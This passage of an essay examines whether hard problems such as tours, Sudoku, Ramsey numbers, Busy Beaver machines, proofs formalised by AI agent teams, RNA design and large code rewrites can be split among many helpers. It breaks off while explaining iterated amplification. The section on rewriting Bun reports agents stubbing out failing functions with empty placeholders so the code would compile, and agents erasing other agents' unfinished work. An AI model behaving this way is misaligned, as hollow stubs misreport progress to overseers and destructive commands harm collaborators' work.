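| Tour of 10 cities, random times | 4% | 69% | 37% | 51% |

A bag filled at random scores 85%, so a score of 97% is less impressive than it sounds. The last column therefore shows how much of the gap between the random score and a perfect one people closed. Even by this measure, they did much better than their rate of exact answers would suggest.

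Yadav, Hsu and colleagues chose their problems to test whether the theory of approximation algorithms predicts how close people come to the best answer. For tours on a map, fast algorithms can guarantee a tour as close to the shortest as anyone wants. For tours with random travel times, no fast algorithm can guarantee a tour within any fixed ratio of the shortest, unless P equals NP. As the theory predicts, people's average scores were better on the map tours, but they found the shortest tour equally often on both kinds.

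A third problem in that experiment, finding the fastest route between two cities on a limited budget, is in theory even easier to approximate. People scored 87% on it and found the best route 56% of the time. It may have been easier simply because most of the best routes were very short.

As puzzles grow, people's ability to find close answers should decline less than their ability to find exact ones. Suppose that a tour consists of neighbourhoods of ten cities each, that a person has an 80% chance of getting each neighbourhood exactly right, and that a mistake makes that part of the tour 10% longer. The tour will be 2% too long on average, whatever its size. But the chance of making no mistakes falls exponentially, as it does in any long series of steps, from 80% for ten cities to 11% for 100 and 1% for 200.

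Real mistakes aren't this regular, but if most errors are local, you would expect the levelling-off at 11% that Dry and colleagues found. People's tours show no scaling failure up to 120 cities when scored by length, but they would probably show one much earlier if only the shortest possible tour counted as correct.

### Learning a rule and keeping track of it

Puzzles such as Sudoku have only one right answer, so a nearly correct answer is still wrong. Researchers can also use them to test whether people have learned a general rule or only how to handle the examples they have seen. In *What underlies rapid learning and systematic generalization in humans?*, Nam and McClelland (2021) taught a single Sudoku technique to 271 people with no experience of the game. The technique is a way to find the digit that must go in a marked cell because it can't go in any other cell of the same row or column.

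The tutorial used one example and never stated the rule in general terms. The participants then practised on 25 similar puzzles, with an explanation after every mistake, and took a test of 64 puzzles. Many of the test puzzles used different digits, a different cell, or a column instead of a row.

Only 88 people, about a third, learned to solve the puzzles consistently during practice. They usually learned within about ten puzzles, improving in sudden steps rather than gradually. They adapted to new digits immediately and performed only slightly worse after most other changes. Most could describe a valid method afterwards. People with more education, particularly in high-school mathematics, were more likely to succeed.

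Every puzzle used the same 9×9 grid, so the experiment shows that people can apply a rule to new cases, but it doesn't show whether they can apply it to larger ones. Two thirds of the participants didn't reliably learn a one-step rule from a worked example and 25 rounds of feedback, which is discouraging for anyone who hopes to have people split up questions for helpers. But those who learned the rule could mostly put it into words, as they would need to do to pass it on.

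Larger puzzles require many such steps, so memory matters. *Decompose, Deduce, and Dispose* (2025), an attempt to model how people solve problems with interlocking constraints, reports two experiments with a variant of Minesweeper. In the first, people's accuracy depended on the order in which they met the subproblems and on whether they could record intermediate results. This suggests that part of the difficulty is remembering earlier deductions, which a scheme could relieve by writing them down.

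Slashdot reported on an analysis of hundreds of Sudoku players and more than 2,000 puzzles, in which difficulty also depended partly on whether the steps were independent or each relied on the one before. Several helpers could work on independent steps at the same time, but would have to wait for one another if the steps formed a chain.

### How people split a task without being told to

In *Humans decompose tasks by trading off utility and computational cost* (2023), Correa, Ho and colleagues studied which subgoals people choose for themselves. In their example, someone who rarely goes directly from work to the post office may find it easier to walk to a familiar café first and plan the rest from there, even if the route is a little longer.

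Their model gives each leg of a journey a score, which is minus the number of steps walked and minus the time spent planning. Suppose that the direct route takes 10 steps and 8 units of planning, for a score of −18. The route through the café takes 12 steps but only 4 units of planning, which makes −16, so the café is a worthwhile subgoal. In general, the value of being at a point s on the way to a goal is

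V(s) = max over z of [score of the leg from s to z + V(z)]

where z is either one of the available subgoals or the goal itself, and V is 0 at the goal. The best set of subgoals is the one with the highest average value over all the journeys that the person might have to make.

Planning time depends on how the person plans. One method is to explore outwards from the start and remember every place visited. Another is to search the same places repeatedly while remembering only the current route. The best subgoals on the same map can differ between the two methods, so the best way to split a task depends on who will work on the pieces.

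Correa and colleagues tested the model on 806 people with 30 networks of points. It matched people's choices better than rival accounts of what an ideal planner would do. Their choices were even closer to a simple heuristic, which is to choose the point that lies on the largest share of the shortest routes between other points. People may therefore follow a heuristic that happens to reduce planning, without working out how much planning each choice would take.

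These choices suit one person who has to plan and walk the whole route. Somebody with a thousand helpers might prefer a split that wastes planning effort but makes the pieces easier to check or combine. The researchers also used networks of only eight points, drawn from the 11,117 different connected networks of that size. On a network of thousands of points, people might not be able to tell which point lies on the most routes.

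### Where the data on large instances run out

The experiments on exact answers also used small instances. Murawski and Bossaerts used at most 12 items, and Yadav, Hsu and colleagues used ten cities throughout. Neither experiment can show whether people's success rate falls steadily as the puzzle grows or drops sharply at a particular size. Finding out would require testing people at many sizes while holding constrainedness fixed, and computing the best answer to each instance.

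The data on tours extend further, but only to 120 dots. If the time per dot stayed the same, a person would take about 29 minutes to complete a tour of 1,000. However, Dry and colleagues used a square 14 centimetres wide and dots 1.5 millimetres across. A thousand dots in that square would be only about 4 millimetres apart on average, so people might no longer see the clusters or the outline they seem to rely on.

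## Proofs in which each larger case needs a new idea

The Ramsey number R(k,k) is the smallest number of party guests that guarantees k mutual friends or k mutual strangers. An argument used to find one Ramsey number may not work for the next, whereas people can draw a tour of 100 cities in the same way as a tour of ten.

### Friends and strangers

R(3,3) is 6, and the proof takes a few lines. If Ann is any one of the six guests, then at least three of the other five are her friends or at least three are strangers to her. Suppose three are her friends. If any two of these three are friends with each other, those two and Ann are three mutual friends. If not, the three are mutual strangers. If three are strangers to Ann instead, the same argument works with "friends" and "strangers" swapped. Five guests aren't enough, because they could sit round a table and each be friends only with their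 two neighbours.

You could also check every possible party. Six guests form 15 pairs, and each pair is either friends or strangers, so there are 2¹⁵, or 32,768, possibilities. Checking one per second would take about nine hours. Since R(4,4) is 18, the same check for R(4,4) involves 18 guests, who form 153 pairs, and 2¹⁵³ is about 10⁴⁶. A computer that checked a billion parties per second would need more than 10²⁹ years.

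The argument about Ann works better for the larger size. Any nine people include three mutual friends or four mutual strangers. Ann has 17 fellow guests, so at least nine are her friends or at least nine are strangers to her. If nine are her friends, they include either four mutual strangers or three mutual friends, who together with Ann make four mutual friends.

The seating plan for five also extends to some larger numbers of guests. Suppose p guests sit round a table, where p is a prime number one more than a multiple of 4. Two guests are friends if the distance between their seats is the remainder when some square number is divided by p. With 5 guests, this means that only neighbours are friends. With 17, guests are friends if they sit 1, 2, 4 or 8 places apart, and no four of them are mutual friends or mutual strangers. Together, the seating plan and the argument about Ann give the exact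 answer for groups of three and four, but they leave a wide range of possible answers for groups of five.

| Size of group | Largest party without one, from the seating plan | Party that must contain one, from the argument about Ann | Exact answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 5 | 6 | 6 |
| 4 | 17 | 18 | 18 |
| 5 | 37 | 50 | Between 43 and 46 |

Mathematicians needed other ideas to narrow the bounds on R(5,5). In 1989 Geoffrey Exoo constructed a party of 42 in which no five people all know each other or are all strangers, which shows that R(5,5) is at least 43. A computer can confirm this almost instantly by checking all 850,668 groups of five. *Study of Exoo's Lower Bound for Ramsey number R(5,5)* (Ge, Jayasooriya and colleagues, 2022) replaces this check with short arguments that a person can follow.

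Progress on lowering the upper limit has been slower, because no single example can show that every party of a given size contains such a group. McKay and Radziszowski lowered the limit to 49, *R(5,5) ≤ 48* (Angeltveit and McKay, 2017) lowered it to 48, and *R(5,5) ≤ 46* (Angeltveit and McKay, 2024) lowered it to the present 46. If a party of 46 had no such group, nobody could have more than 24 friends, because any 25 people include four mutual friends or five mutual strangers. Nobody could be a stranger to more than 24 others either, so everyone would have between 21 and 24 friends. Each guest would therefore split the others into friends and strangers, two smaller parties of a kind that mathematicians already know a lot about. This split is easy to find, but showing that no two such parties can be combined into a party of 46 without such a group took linear programming and computer checks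 of a large number of cases.

Solutions for one size don't necessarily extend to the next. An open computing project by cahlen took 130 seconds to try all 2⁴² ways of adding one guest to Exoo's party, and none worked. None of the 656 known parties of 42 can take another guest, so if a party of 43 exists, removing any one guest must leave a party of 42 that nobody has found. Most experts believe R(5,5) is 43, because long computer searches for a party of 43 have failed.

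The project still gave the bounds as 43 and 46 in 2026, though bounds on related numbers have improved. *Reinforced Generation of Combinatorial Structures* (Nagda, Raghavan and Thakurta, 2026) raised the lower bounds for nine other Ramsey numbers using AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system in which a language model writes and revises programs. *An exact value for the Ramsey number R(K_5, K_{5-e})* (Angeltveit, 2026) showed that 30 guests are enough to guarantee either five mutual friends or five people with at most one pair of friends among them.

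### Machines that run for a long time before stopping

The Busy Beaver problem is more extreme, because no algorithm can settle every size. It concerns Turing machines, simple theoretical computers that move along an endless tape of 0s and 1s, one square at a time. A machine is always in one of n states, and a table of rules determines what it writes on each square, which way it moves and which state it enters next, or whether it stops. BB(n) is the largest number of steps that any n-state machine takes before stopping when it starts on a tape of 0s, excluding machines that never stop.

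You can work out BB(1) in your head. If a one-state machine doesn't stop at its first step, it moves to another 0 in the same state, so it repeats that step forever. BB(1) is therefore 1. Quanta Magazine's *Busy Beaver Hunters Reach Numbers That Overwhelm Ordinary Math* (2025) lists the next four values as 6, 21, 107 and 47,176,870.

In 1990, Marxen and Buntrock found the five-state machine that stops after 47,176,870 steps. *BusyBeaver(5) is 47,176,870* (Mill, 2024) explains that the hard part was proving that any machine that runs for longer never stops. An online collaboration called bbchallenge proved this in 2024 using Coq, a proof assistant that, like Lean, checks every step. The rules allow about 63 trillion five-state machines, but many are effectively duplicates. The proof had to deal with 181,385,789 of them, according to *Researchers Formally Verify Fifth Busy Beaver Value S(5)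 = 47,176,870* (marvinborner). General-purpose programs settled nearly all of these by recognising patterns such as endless loops, but 13 machines needed individual proofs.

No algorithm can compute BB(n) for every n. If one could, we could find out whether any machine ever stops by running it for BB(n) steps, since a machine still running after that will never stop. Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can answer this question for every machine. A tree of helpers that follows fixed rules is itself an algorithm, so it can't compute BB(n) for every n either, however many helpers it has.

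At some size, even the usual axioms of mathematics are not enough. Aaronson, in *Life, blogging, and the Busy Beaver function go on*, reports that the standard axioms of set theory can't determine BB(745). The bbchallenge wiki's monthly bulletin, *TMBR* (2026), describes a machine with only 493 states that never stops, though even a stronger set of axioms can't prove this. Both results assume that the axioms don't contradict themselves.

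The difficulty begins much earlier, at six states. BB(6) was still unsolved in July 2026, according to the bbchallenge wiki's *BB(6)*. Volunteers had reduced the list of undecided machines to 1,416 by November 2025, as the bbchallenge wiki's *TMBR* (2025) reports, and they shortened it again in February 2026. One of the undecided machines is Antihydra, which in effect starts from 8 and repeatedly adds half the number, rounded down, giving 8, 12, 18, 27, 40, 60 and so on. It stops only if, at some point, it has produced more than twice as many odd numbers as even ones. Odd and even numbers seem to turn up about equally often, so Antihydra almost certainly runs for ever, but nobody knows how to prove it. The question resembles the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem about a similar rule.

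### What the rules of proof allow

Some arguments become unmanageable only because the rules restrict which steps they can use. According to the pigeonhole principle, n + 1 pigeons can't each have their own hole if there are only n holes. This is obvious to anyone who can count, whatever n is. Suppose a computer has to prove it by deriving a contradiction from two kinds of statement, such as "pigeon 1 is in hole 1 or hole 2 or hole 3" and "pigeon 1 is not in hole 1 or pigeon 2 is not in hole 1". The computer may use only one rule, called resolution, which derives "B or C" from "A or B" and "not A or C".

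Armin Haken proved in 1985 that every resolution proof of the pigeonhole principle is exponentially long. Resolution has no way to count, so the shortest known proofs track which sets of holes the pigeons could fill. With 50 holes, there are about 10¹⁵ such sets.

Stephen Cook had already shown in 1976 that the proof becomes short if the computer may also define new facts in terms of old ones. Suppose that 51 pigeons each had one of 50 holes to themselves. The last pigeon leaves, and if another pigeon is in hole 50, it moves to the hole that was just vacated. Now 50 pigeons each have one of 49 holes to themselves. Repeating this leaves two pigeons each with a hole to themselves when there is only one hole, which is impossible. The new facts record where each pigeon is after each move. For example, pigeon 7 is now in hole 3 if it was there before, or if it was in hole 50 and the last pigeon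 was in hole 3. The proof's length grows roughly as n⁴, which for 50 holes is about six million.

In 1987 Samuel Buss found short proofs of the pigeonhole principle in ordinary textbook logic, which allows more complicated statements than lists joined by "or". Such statements can express how many pigeons the first few holes contain, so the proofs can work by counting.

These results apply to some ways of splitting a question. Suppose each helper may only pick a statement, such as "pigeon 1 is in hole 1", and pass on two subquestions, one that assumes the statement is true and one that assumes it is false. The resulting tree amounts to a resolution proof, so it needs exponentially many helpers. A scheme that let helpers define new notions would not face this barrier. If splitting fails on a problem family in an experiment, the failure is therefore hard to interpret unless the experimenter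 reports what kinds of subquestion the helpers could ask.

### Dividing a known proof among AI agents

In 2026 two companies used teams of AI agents to translate very long proofs into Lean. Anthropic's agents worked on Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is greater than 2. Axiom's agents worked on the classification of finite simple groups, the complete list of the building blocks of finite symmetry. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) puts the original proof at roughly 15,000 pages, in more than 500 articles by about 100 mathematicians. Martin's *Safely scaling multi-agent teams with Claude Fable 5.2* (2026) describes how Anthropic later repeated the Fermat project with a larger team.

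| Project | Agents | Time | Lines of Lean | What the agents had to start from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fermat, August 2026 | Dozens | 11 days | 13 million | A published proof and existing Lean libraries |
| Fermat, repeated | 1,000 | 28.7 hours | About 2 million | 60 statements to prove, a one-sentence sketch, definitions and 47 proved lemmas |
| Finite simple groups | Dozens | 24 days | 43.1 million | A plan with 108 milestones, drawn from 139 works |

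The agents in the August project followed Andrew Wiles's overall argument, in a version simplified by three other mathematicians, and worked out the smaller statements themselves. According to Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean*, the only mathematics people wrote was a one-line statement of the theorem, though they occasionally advised on priorities. Anthropic reports that the agents failed in their first attempts because they lost track of the state of the project and stopped collaborating effectively.

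The agents succeeded after switching to Prove2Me. DAPLab (2026), a Columbia University group, describes the platform as a shared tree of statements linked by Lean proofs. An agent could either prove a statement or split it into smaller ones, and a proof could rely on the smaller statements before anyone had proved them. Any agent could look up which statements were still open, so none had to remember the whole project.

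Lean made it safe to combine so many pieces. The final proof uses 29,511 theorems. If each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance of containing an unnoticed error, the chance that all were correct would be about one in seven trillion. Prove2Me checked each proof separately, assuming the statements below it were true, so Anthropic's team rebuilt the whole tree as a single project. A separate tool confirmed that the final statement was the intended one. With these checks, nobody has to trust the agents' intermediate statements. A badly chosen one could waste time, but it couldn't make Lean accept a false version of the theorem.

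To avoid wasting time, agents usually checked that a statement was true before anyone tried to prove it. On the last day, a reviewing agent passed a false lemma after arguing through a case it should have computed, but another agent did the computation and found a counterexample before anyone started a proof.

The agents also found it hard to judge how difficult a piece would be. One estimated that a lemma would take days, but another noticed that it depended on a theorem expected to take months. A different step, expected to take weeks, took two hours and 16 minutes, mainly because the agent working on it had already written a proof that contained the hard part. A worker who knew nothing about the rest of the project would have lacked that advantage.

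Working in isolation led to a lot of duplication. About two in five theorem statements in the proof files also appear word for word in another file, and more than 300 files contain the same basic lemma. The repeat run had one lead agent and 999 helpers, which shared a database for claiming tasks and leaving notes. It produced a proof one-seventh as long and used a third as many output tokens, the pieces of text a model generates. However, it isn't a clean test of larger teams, because it also used a newer model and started with 59 intermediate milestones and lemmas from the first run.

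For the finite simple groups, Axiom's staff directed the agents and supplied the initial plan, which Cureton, Ilin and colleagues published in *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*. The Chinese technology site 虎嗅网 reports in *AI补全人类史上最大数学证明，数学家当场泪崩* (2026) that the system worked through about 380 smaller tasks. Lean's checks exposed 34 notable departures from the published record, the most serious of them in the Unbalanced Group Theorem. Cook (2026) writes in *The Unbalanced Group Theorem* that the theorem is true but its proof was wrong.

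A step in John Walter's 1986 proof fails for the group PSL₂(49), according to 虎嗅网. The repair required a new theorem, which Axiom proved with the group theorists Richard Lyons and Ronald Solomon, building on Solomon's 1976 work. So even a project to translate a known proof needed some new mathematics. Splitting the published argument into smaller pieces would not have made the false step true.

### Finding a proof that nobody has

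Kevin Buzzard, who leads a project to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem by hand, said that Anthropic's result reveals nothing about mathematics but a great deal about formalisation (The Next Web, *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it*). The agents divided and completed an enormous proof whose main ideas people had already found. Nobody knows the main ideas needed to determine R(5,5) or BB(6), so there is no plan to divide.

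OpenAI's work on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, is closer to that situation. In September 2026, about 10,000 agents working under mathematicians' direction proved that the equations can "blow up", meaning a solution breaks down after a finite time, Quanta Magazine reports. This settled one of the Millennium Prize problems. The effort began on 1 September, cost millions of dollars and used an unreleased model, according to Axios' *OpenAI's historic math solution overshadowed by credit controversy* (2026). The agents exchanged 2.7 million messages and produced about 130 billion output tokens for this problem alone, according to OpenAI figures quoted by the programmer Simon Willison. The August Fermat project used about six billion. Translating the Navier–Stokes proof into Lean and checking it took only another 17 hours.

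It is disputed how much of the central idea the agents found themselves. OpenAI started after hearing rumours that others had solved two of the prize problems, and even a rumour that a proof exists helps in deciding where to search. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster alleged that OpenAI had learned of the progress he and Levent Alpöge had made and adopted their method. Scientific American reports that OpenAI's solution used a similar method, but that Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI emphatically denied that the pair's work had influenced it.

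The size of the team doesn't show that splitting the problem solved it. Ten thousand agents might have combined thousands of partial results, or one might have had the crucial idea while the others pursued dead ends. To tell these apart, an experimenter could give the same number of tokens to agents that can't communicate and see whether any of them finds a proof.

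## Design tasks: RNA molecules and large programs

In a design task, you have to produce something that meets a specification, such as an RNA molecule that folds into a given shape or a program that behaves in a given way. Many different answers may be acceptable. A change to one part of a design can stop another part from working. The proofs that AI agents divided among themselves were easier in this respect, because a lemma stays proved whatever happens to the rest of the project.

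How well a design method works on large tasks depends more on how the parts interact than on how many there are. For example, a design might have 20 parts with four options each. If each part works or fails by itself, 80 tests cover every option. If the parts form a line and each only has to fit the next, there are 19 neighbouring pairs with 16 combinations each, so 304 tests are enough. If success depends on all 20 choices at once, there are 4²⁰ combinations, or about a trillion.

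### Finding a sequence that folds into a given shape

RNA is a chain built from four kinds of nucleotide, written A, C, G and U. The chain folds back on itself and some nucleotides pair up: G with C, A with U or, more weakly, G with U. A fast program can predict these pairs from the sequence, but Cazenave (2026) explains in *The Montparnasse Algorithm for RNA Design* that it is hard to do the reverse and find a sequence that folds into a given set of pairs.

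For example, suppose that the target has 12 nucleotides. The first four should pair with the last four to form a stem, leaving a loop of four in the middle. A designer can proceed like this:

1. Give each of the four pairs one of the six permitted combinations (GC, CG, AU, UA, GU or UG) and each loop position any of the four letters. There are 331,776 ways to do this.
2. Run a folding simulator, which estimates the energy of the possible folds and returns the one with the lowest energy.
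3. Compare the predicted pairs with the target. If they differ, change some letters and try again.

The sequence GGGGAAAACCCC works. GGGGGGGGCCCC is riskier, because the Cs could pair with letters 2 to 5 instead of letters 1 to 4, which also makes four pairs. A good sequence therefore has to favour the target and disfavour every other fold. According to *Computational RNA secondary structure design* (2007), Dirks and colleagues named these aims positive and negative design.

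You can do much of the positive design one stem at a time, but negative design involves the whole molecule. If a target has 21 stems and you give them all the same sequence, the left half of each stem matches the right halves of all 21, which makes 21 intended matches and 420 unintended ones. Using a different sequence for each stem helps, but short stems have few sequences to choose from. A stem of four pairs has 1,296 possible sequences, while a stem of two pairs has 36, only four of which use just the strong G–C pairs.

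This helps to explain which targets are difficult. *DesiRNA*, which describes a design program of the same name, lists short stems, large internal loops, junctions where several stems meet, and zigzag patterns. The longest targets are often also symmetrical or repetitive, which gives the wrong parts more ways to pair.

### The rules that players found

Eterna is an online game, released in 2011, in which the public designs RNA. As Rowles (2013) describes in *Power to the people*, a player typically starts with a string of As and a target shape, and changes letters until the string folds correctly. Players developed rules of thumb such as these:

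- Leave unpaired positions as A, which is less likely to form unwanted pairs.
- Use G–C pairs where stems meet, because they are the strongest.
- Put a G at certain positions in a loop to make it more stable.
- Vary the direction of the G–C pairs, so that the halves of different stems don't match.

Some of these rules were precise enough for a program to follow. In *RNA design rules from a massive open laboratory* (2014), Lee and colleagues used machine learning to combine the players' best strategies into a program called EteRNABot. Both the players and EteRNABot outperformed earlier programs in a dozen design tests, in which a laboratory made the molecules and measured how they folded.

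Other parts of the players' skill were harder to capture. *EternaBrain* (2019) describes a neural network trained on 30,477 moves by top players. The network predicted the letter they chose 51% of the time and the position they changed 34% of the time. *Solving the RNA design problem with reinforcement learning* (2018) describes a program that practised on random targets. The program learned some of the players' advanced strategies on its own but missed others, possibly because its practice targets didn't require them.

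### The Eterna100 benchmark

*Principles for predicting RNA secondary structure design difficulty* (Anderson-Lee et al., 2016) presents Eterna100, a benchmark of 100 of the game's puzzles with targets of 12 to 400 nucleotides. Players had solved all 100, while the best of the six programs tested, MODENA, solved 54. The players' score is partly due to how the benchmark was built, since it consists of puzzles that someone in a large community had solved. It doesn't show that any one person could solve them all.

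Later programs closed the gap. A revised benchmark, Eterna100-v2, changes 19 puzzles so that all 100 have solutions under a newer energy model (*Designing RNAs with Language Models*, 2026). The programs in the table had different time limits and sometimes different energy models, so small differences between scores mean little.

| Solver | Version | Puzzles solved | Conditions |
|---|---|---|---|
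| Eterna players | Original | 100 | Many players, no common time limit |
| RNAinverse, an early program | Original | 28 | Tested in 2016 |
| MODENA | Original | 54 | Tested in 2016 |
| Reinforcement learning, 2018 | Original | 60 | Trained on random targets |
| EternaBrain, 2019 | Original | 61 | Neural network plus six player strategies |
| NEMO, 2018 | Original | 95 | Random search guided by handwritten rules |
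| DesiRNA | Original | 90 | Median of five runs, 30 minutes per puzzle |
| Montparnasse, 2026 | Original | 96 | Median of five runs, 30 minutes per puzzle |
| Two learned models, 2026 | v2 | 81 each | Up to 10,000 candidates per puzzle |
| KnitNet, 2026 | v2 | 97 | Extended search |

*RNA Design via Conditioned Flow Matching and Finite-Policy Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the scores for the two learned models, RNA-IFlow-RL and RNA-Design-LM. Cazenave's program, Montparnasse, has now solved every puzzle in the original benchmark, though not all within 30 minutes. It solved the last one, puzzle 99, in a separate 84-minute run.

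Simple rules can solve many of the puzzles. Montparnasse starts with preferences much like the players' rules. It uses G–C pairs, in either direction, about 96% of the time, and favours A in unpaired positions and G at the start of some loops. It solves 55 of the 100 puzzles within a second, and Cazenave attributes these solutions almost entirely to the initial preferences.

### Why more workers don't always help

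The harder puzzles require coordinated changes. RNAinverse changes one letter or pair at random and keeps the change if it brings the fold closer to the target. In puzzle 90, fixing one fault requires swapping an A and a G. Changing either letter alone makes the sequence worse, so a method that evaluates each change separately rejects both.

If a search has a 20% chance of solving a puzzle in a day, ten independent searches should have a 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or 89%, chance of solving it. Cazenave found that this formula works for easy puzzles but not for hard ones, because the searches keep finding the same partial designs and getting stuck on the same faults. At one point on puzzle 100, which has 382 nucleotides, the seven best sequences all had the same five faults, even though they seemed reasonably diverse, differing from one another at 3% to 10% of positions.

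Montparnasse therefore gives its workers a shared list that holds only one design for each combination of faults. On puzzle 100, a run without this rule still had five faults after more than five and a half hours, while a run with it got down to two in about two and a half hours. The list could still fill up with small variations on one design, so Cazenave added a second rule that requires several stems to differ.

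*KnitNet* (Panescu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses the faults in a candidate sequence to decide how to split the problem. It first lists the pairs that the simulator gets wrong. If a nucleotide from one stem pairs with a nucleotide from another, it links the two stems and changes them together. If the repair causes a fault elsewhere, it can add that part of the molecule to the group. Across five benchmarks, this method increased the share of targets solved by an average of 21 percentage points compared with generating more candidates, and took 70% less time.

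This suggests that giving each helper in a tree one stem is a poor way to divide a large RNA target. Each helper needs to know which sequences the others have used, and fixing some faults requires two helpers to change their stems at the same time. The best division may also depend on faults that appear only after the pieces are combined.

Splitting can be more useful for showing that a target is impossible. If a small piece of the target has a more stable alternative fold whatever sequence you choose, no sequence will work for the whole target. The program CountingDesign examines pieces by trying every sequence. It can handle only pieces of up to 14 nucleotides, according to *Probabilistic RNA designability via interpretable ensemble approximation and dynamic decomposition*, because a piece of that length already has 268 million possible sequences.

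Size can also cause practical problems. When Eterna's organisers asked players to redesign the RNA of the ribosome, which is much longer than anything in Eterna100, the game drew several nucleotides on top of one another and players couldn't select some of them. *Community science designed ribosomes with beneficial phenotypes* (2023) reports that players found the molecules' size and complexity overwhelming.

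### Rewriting a program that already exists

Large programs also have parts that constrain one another, yet AI agents have divided some of them successfully. Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, describes moving Bun, a tool for running and packaging JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The Zig version had 535,496 lines of code. Sumner alone supervised up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude at a time, and the new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. The model use would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner, who works for Anthropic, estimates that the work would have taken three engineers a year.

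The work went roughly like this:

1. Sumner spent about three hours with Claude deciding how to express common Zig patterns in Rust, and Claude recorded the decisions in a guide. Agents also compiled a table of how long the program needs each piece of data in memory.
2. After a trial on three files, agents translated all 1,448 files separately. One agent wrote each new file, two others looked for mistakes and a fourth applied the corrections.
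3. None of the code worked at this point. Agents divided it into about 100 separately compiled packages and fixed around 16,000 errors that appeared when they tried to compile them.
4. Agents ran the existing tests and fixed the failures. The number of failing test files fell from 972 to 23 within two days of the first full run.

In step 2, an agent could translate a file without understanding all of Bun, because the old file specified what the new one had to do and the guide kept choices consistent between agents. People who program in ten-minute relays similarly depend on written notes. Bun's tests were in TypeScript, so they worked on the new version without translation.

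The interactions were still the difficult part. Sumner found that the trickiest errors came from circular dependencies, in which two packages each need the other. Agents had to work out where the code involved should go before they could fix the rest. The agents also interfered with one another early on, when they shared one working copy of the code. Some ran commands that set aside or erased other agents' unfinished work, until Sumner banned those commands.

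GitHub moved the software that runs its Copilot agent from TypeScript to Rust more gradually. *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) reports that the team replaced one component at a time and shipped 135 releases during the move, so each new component had to work with the existing system. The new code has more than 800,000 lines and took about three and a half months. Model use cost about $120,000, and one engineer, Stephen Toub, spent about three weeks of his time on the project. Toub also wrote GitHub's own account, *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026). *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration* (Jovanović, 2026) notes that colleagues reviewed the work and built the connections to other programming languages, although headlines credited Toub alone.

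Some programs are easier to divide than others. Willison (2026) quotes a developer who used agents to port about 25,000 lines of a JavaScript engine to Rust in two weeks. The developer started with parts that were fairly self-contained and well tested, and required the new code's output to match the old code's byte for byte.

### Designing a program from nothing

Agents can also work from tests without translating old code. Scott Chacon used a swarm of agents to write a new version of Git, the program developers use to track changes to code. He wanted a library that other programs could call directly, so the new version needed a different structure from the original. Git's existing tests, more than 42,000 of them, defined how the new version should behave.

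OpenAI went further and built a product from scratch. According to OpenAI's *harness engineering*, three engineers directed agents that wrote about a million lines of code in roughly 1,500 sets of changes over five months. The engineers first put all their guidance in one large file. When that failed, they gave the agents a short overview that pointed to more detailed documents.

So agents can divide up a large software project without an existing program to work from. OpenAI's project took about 14 times as long as the Bun rewrite, but it used different models and may have had fewer agents working at once, so the difference is weak evidence of how much an existing program helps. The projects differ more clearly in what counts as a correct answer. Engineer's Codex argues that new software is harder to verify because people still have to decide how it should work and which features it needs,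 often through trial and error.

Modern Descartes' *What's in a codebase?* suggests first settling the main data structures and the boundaries between components, after which agents could work on the components in parallel. When agents rewrite an existing program, earlier engineers have already made most of these decisions, so success is weak evidence that agents can divide a new system well.

### When a design passes the test but doesn't work

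A folding simulator and a test suite are both partial verifiers, because a design can pass and still be bad. *Crowdsourced RNA design discovers diverse, reversible, efficient, self-contained molecular switches* (2022) describes the energy calculations available to Eterna players as imperfect approximations, so researchers also have to make the molecules and measure them.

Even two settings of the same simulator can give different results. An unpaired nucleotide beside a stem can make the stem more stable. Under one setting, the simulator counts this benefit for every neighbouring stem, even if the nucleotide couldn't physically stabilise them all. All three of Cazenave's long runs on puzzle 100 succeeded under that setting. Under the stricter setting that Eterna uses for scoring, every long run failed and only one of five 30-minute runs succeeded. A program can therefore appear better at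 design because its simulator is more lenient.

Bun's tests made more than a million checks on some platforms, but Sumner reports 19 known cases where something that worked in the old version broke in the new one, all since fixed. In one case, agents had left a temporary number in the code that lowered the limit on stored file names from 8.4 million to 270,272. The tests passed, but some real projects exceeded the new limit. Earlier, when Sumner asked the agents to make all the packages compile, they replaced some of the functions that had errors with empty placeholders.

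Anthropic faced a similar problem when it moved the main service through which customers use Claude from Python to Rust. Claude wrote the core of the new version in about a week, but customers often rely on quirks that no test covers. Anthropic's *Migrating our Messages API to Rust* (2026) describes how the team checked the new service against the old one, with agents tracking down the differences. This comparison can reveal behaviour nobody thought to test, but it requires an old service.

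A partial verifier can also become less reliable as designs get larger, even if its error rate stays the same. Suppose it passes every good design and 1% of bad ones. If one candidate in ten is good, about 92% of the designs that pass are good. If a larger task has only one good candidate in a thousand, only about 9% of those that pass are good. A scheme that generates candidates until one passes could appear to succeed at both sizes, although most of its larger designs wouldn't work.

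## Training a model on answers assembled from smaller instances

The agents that rewrote Bun had to split up the job themselves and would have to do so again for the next program. Iterated amplification is meant to avoid that repeated work by training a model on the combined answers.

### One round of training

Suppose that 64 people each have a fixed person to whom they pass any parcel they receive, and that no two people pass to the same person. The question is who will hold Ann's parcel after 13 passes. The overseer, H, knows how to split the question but can only look up one pass at a time. The current model, X, reads the whole list of who passes to whom, but can't yet follow 13 passes. A round goes like this:

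1. H asks X who will hold Ann's parcel after six passes. X answers Bob.
2. H asks X who will hold a parcel six passes after Bob has it. X answers Carol.
3. H looks up the person Carol passes to, who is Dan, and answers the original question with "Dan".
4. X trains on the question about 13 passes and the answer "Dan", without seeing the subquestions.

At first X answers at random, so H can answer only questions about two or three passes, which H can do without help. Once X has learned to answer those, H can use X to answer questions about four to seven passes, then eight to 15, and so on. The combined system, Amplify^H(X), stays slightly more capable than X, and X keeps learning from it.

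A person would be too slow to produce every training example, so a second model, H′, learns to imitate the overseer. In the version that Christiano and colleagues built, four processes run at the same time:

1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help, and the system records every subquestion and final answer that H gives.
2. H′ trains on these records.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers many more questions with X's help.
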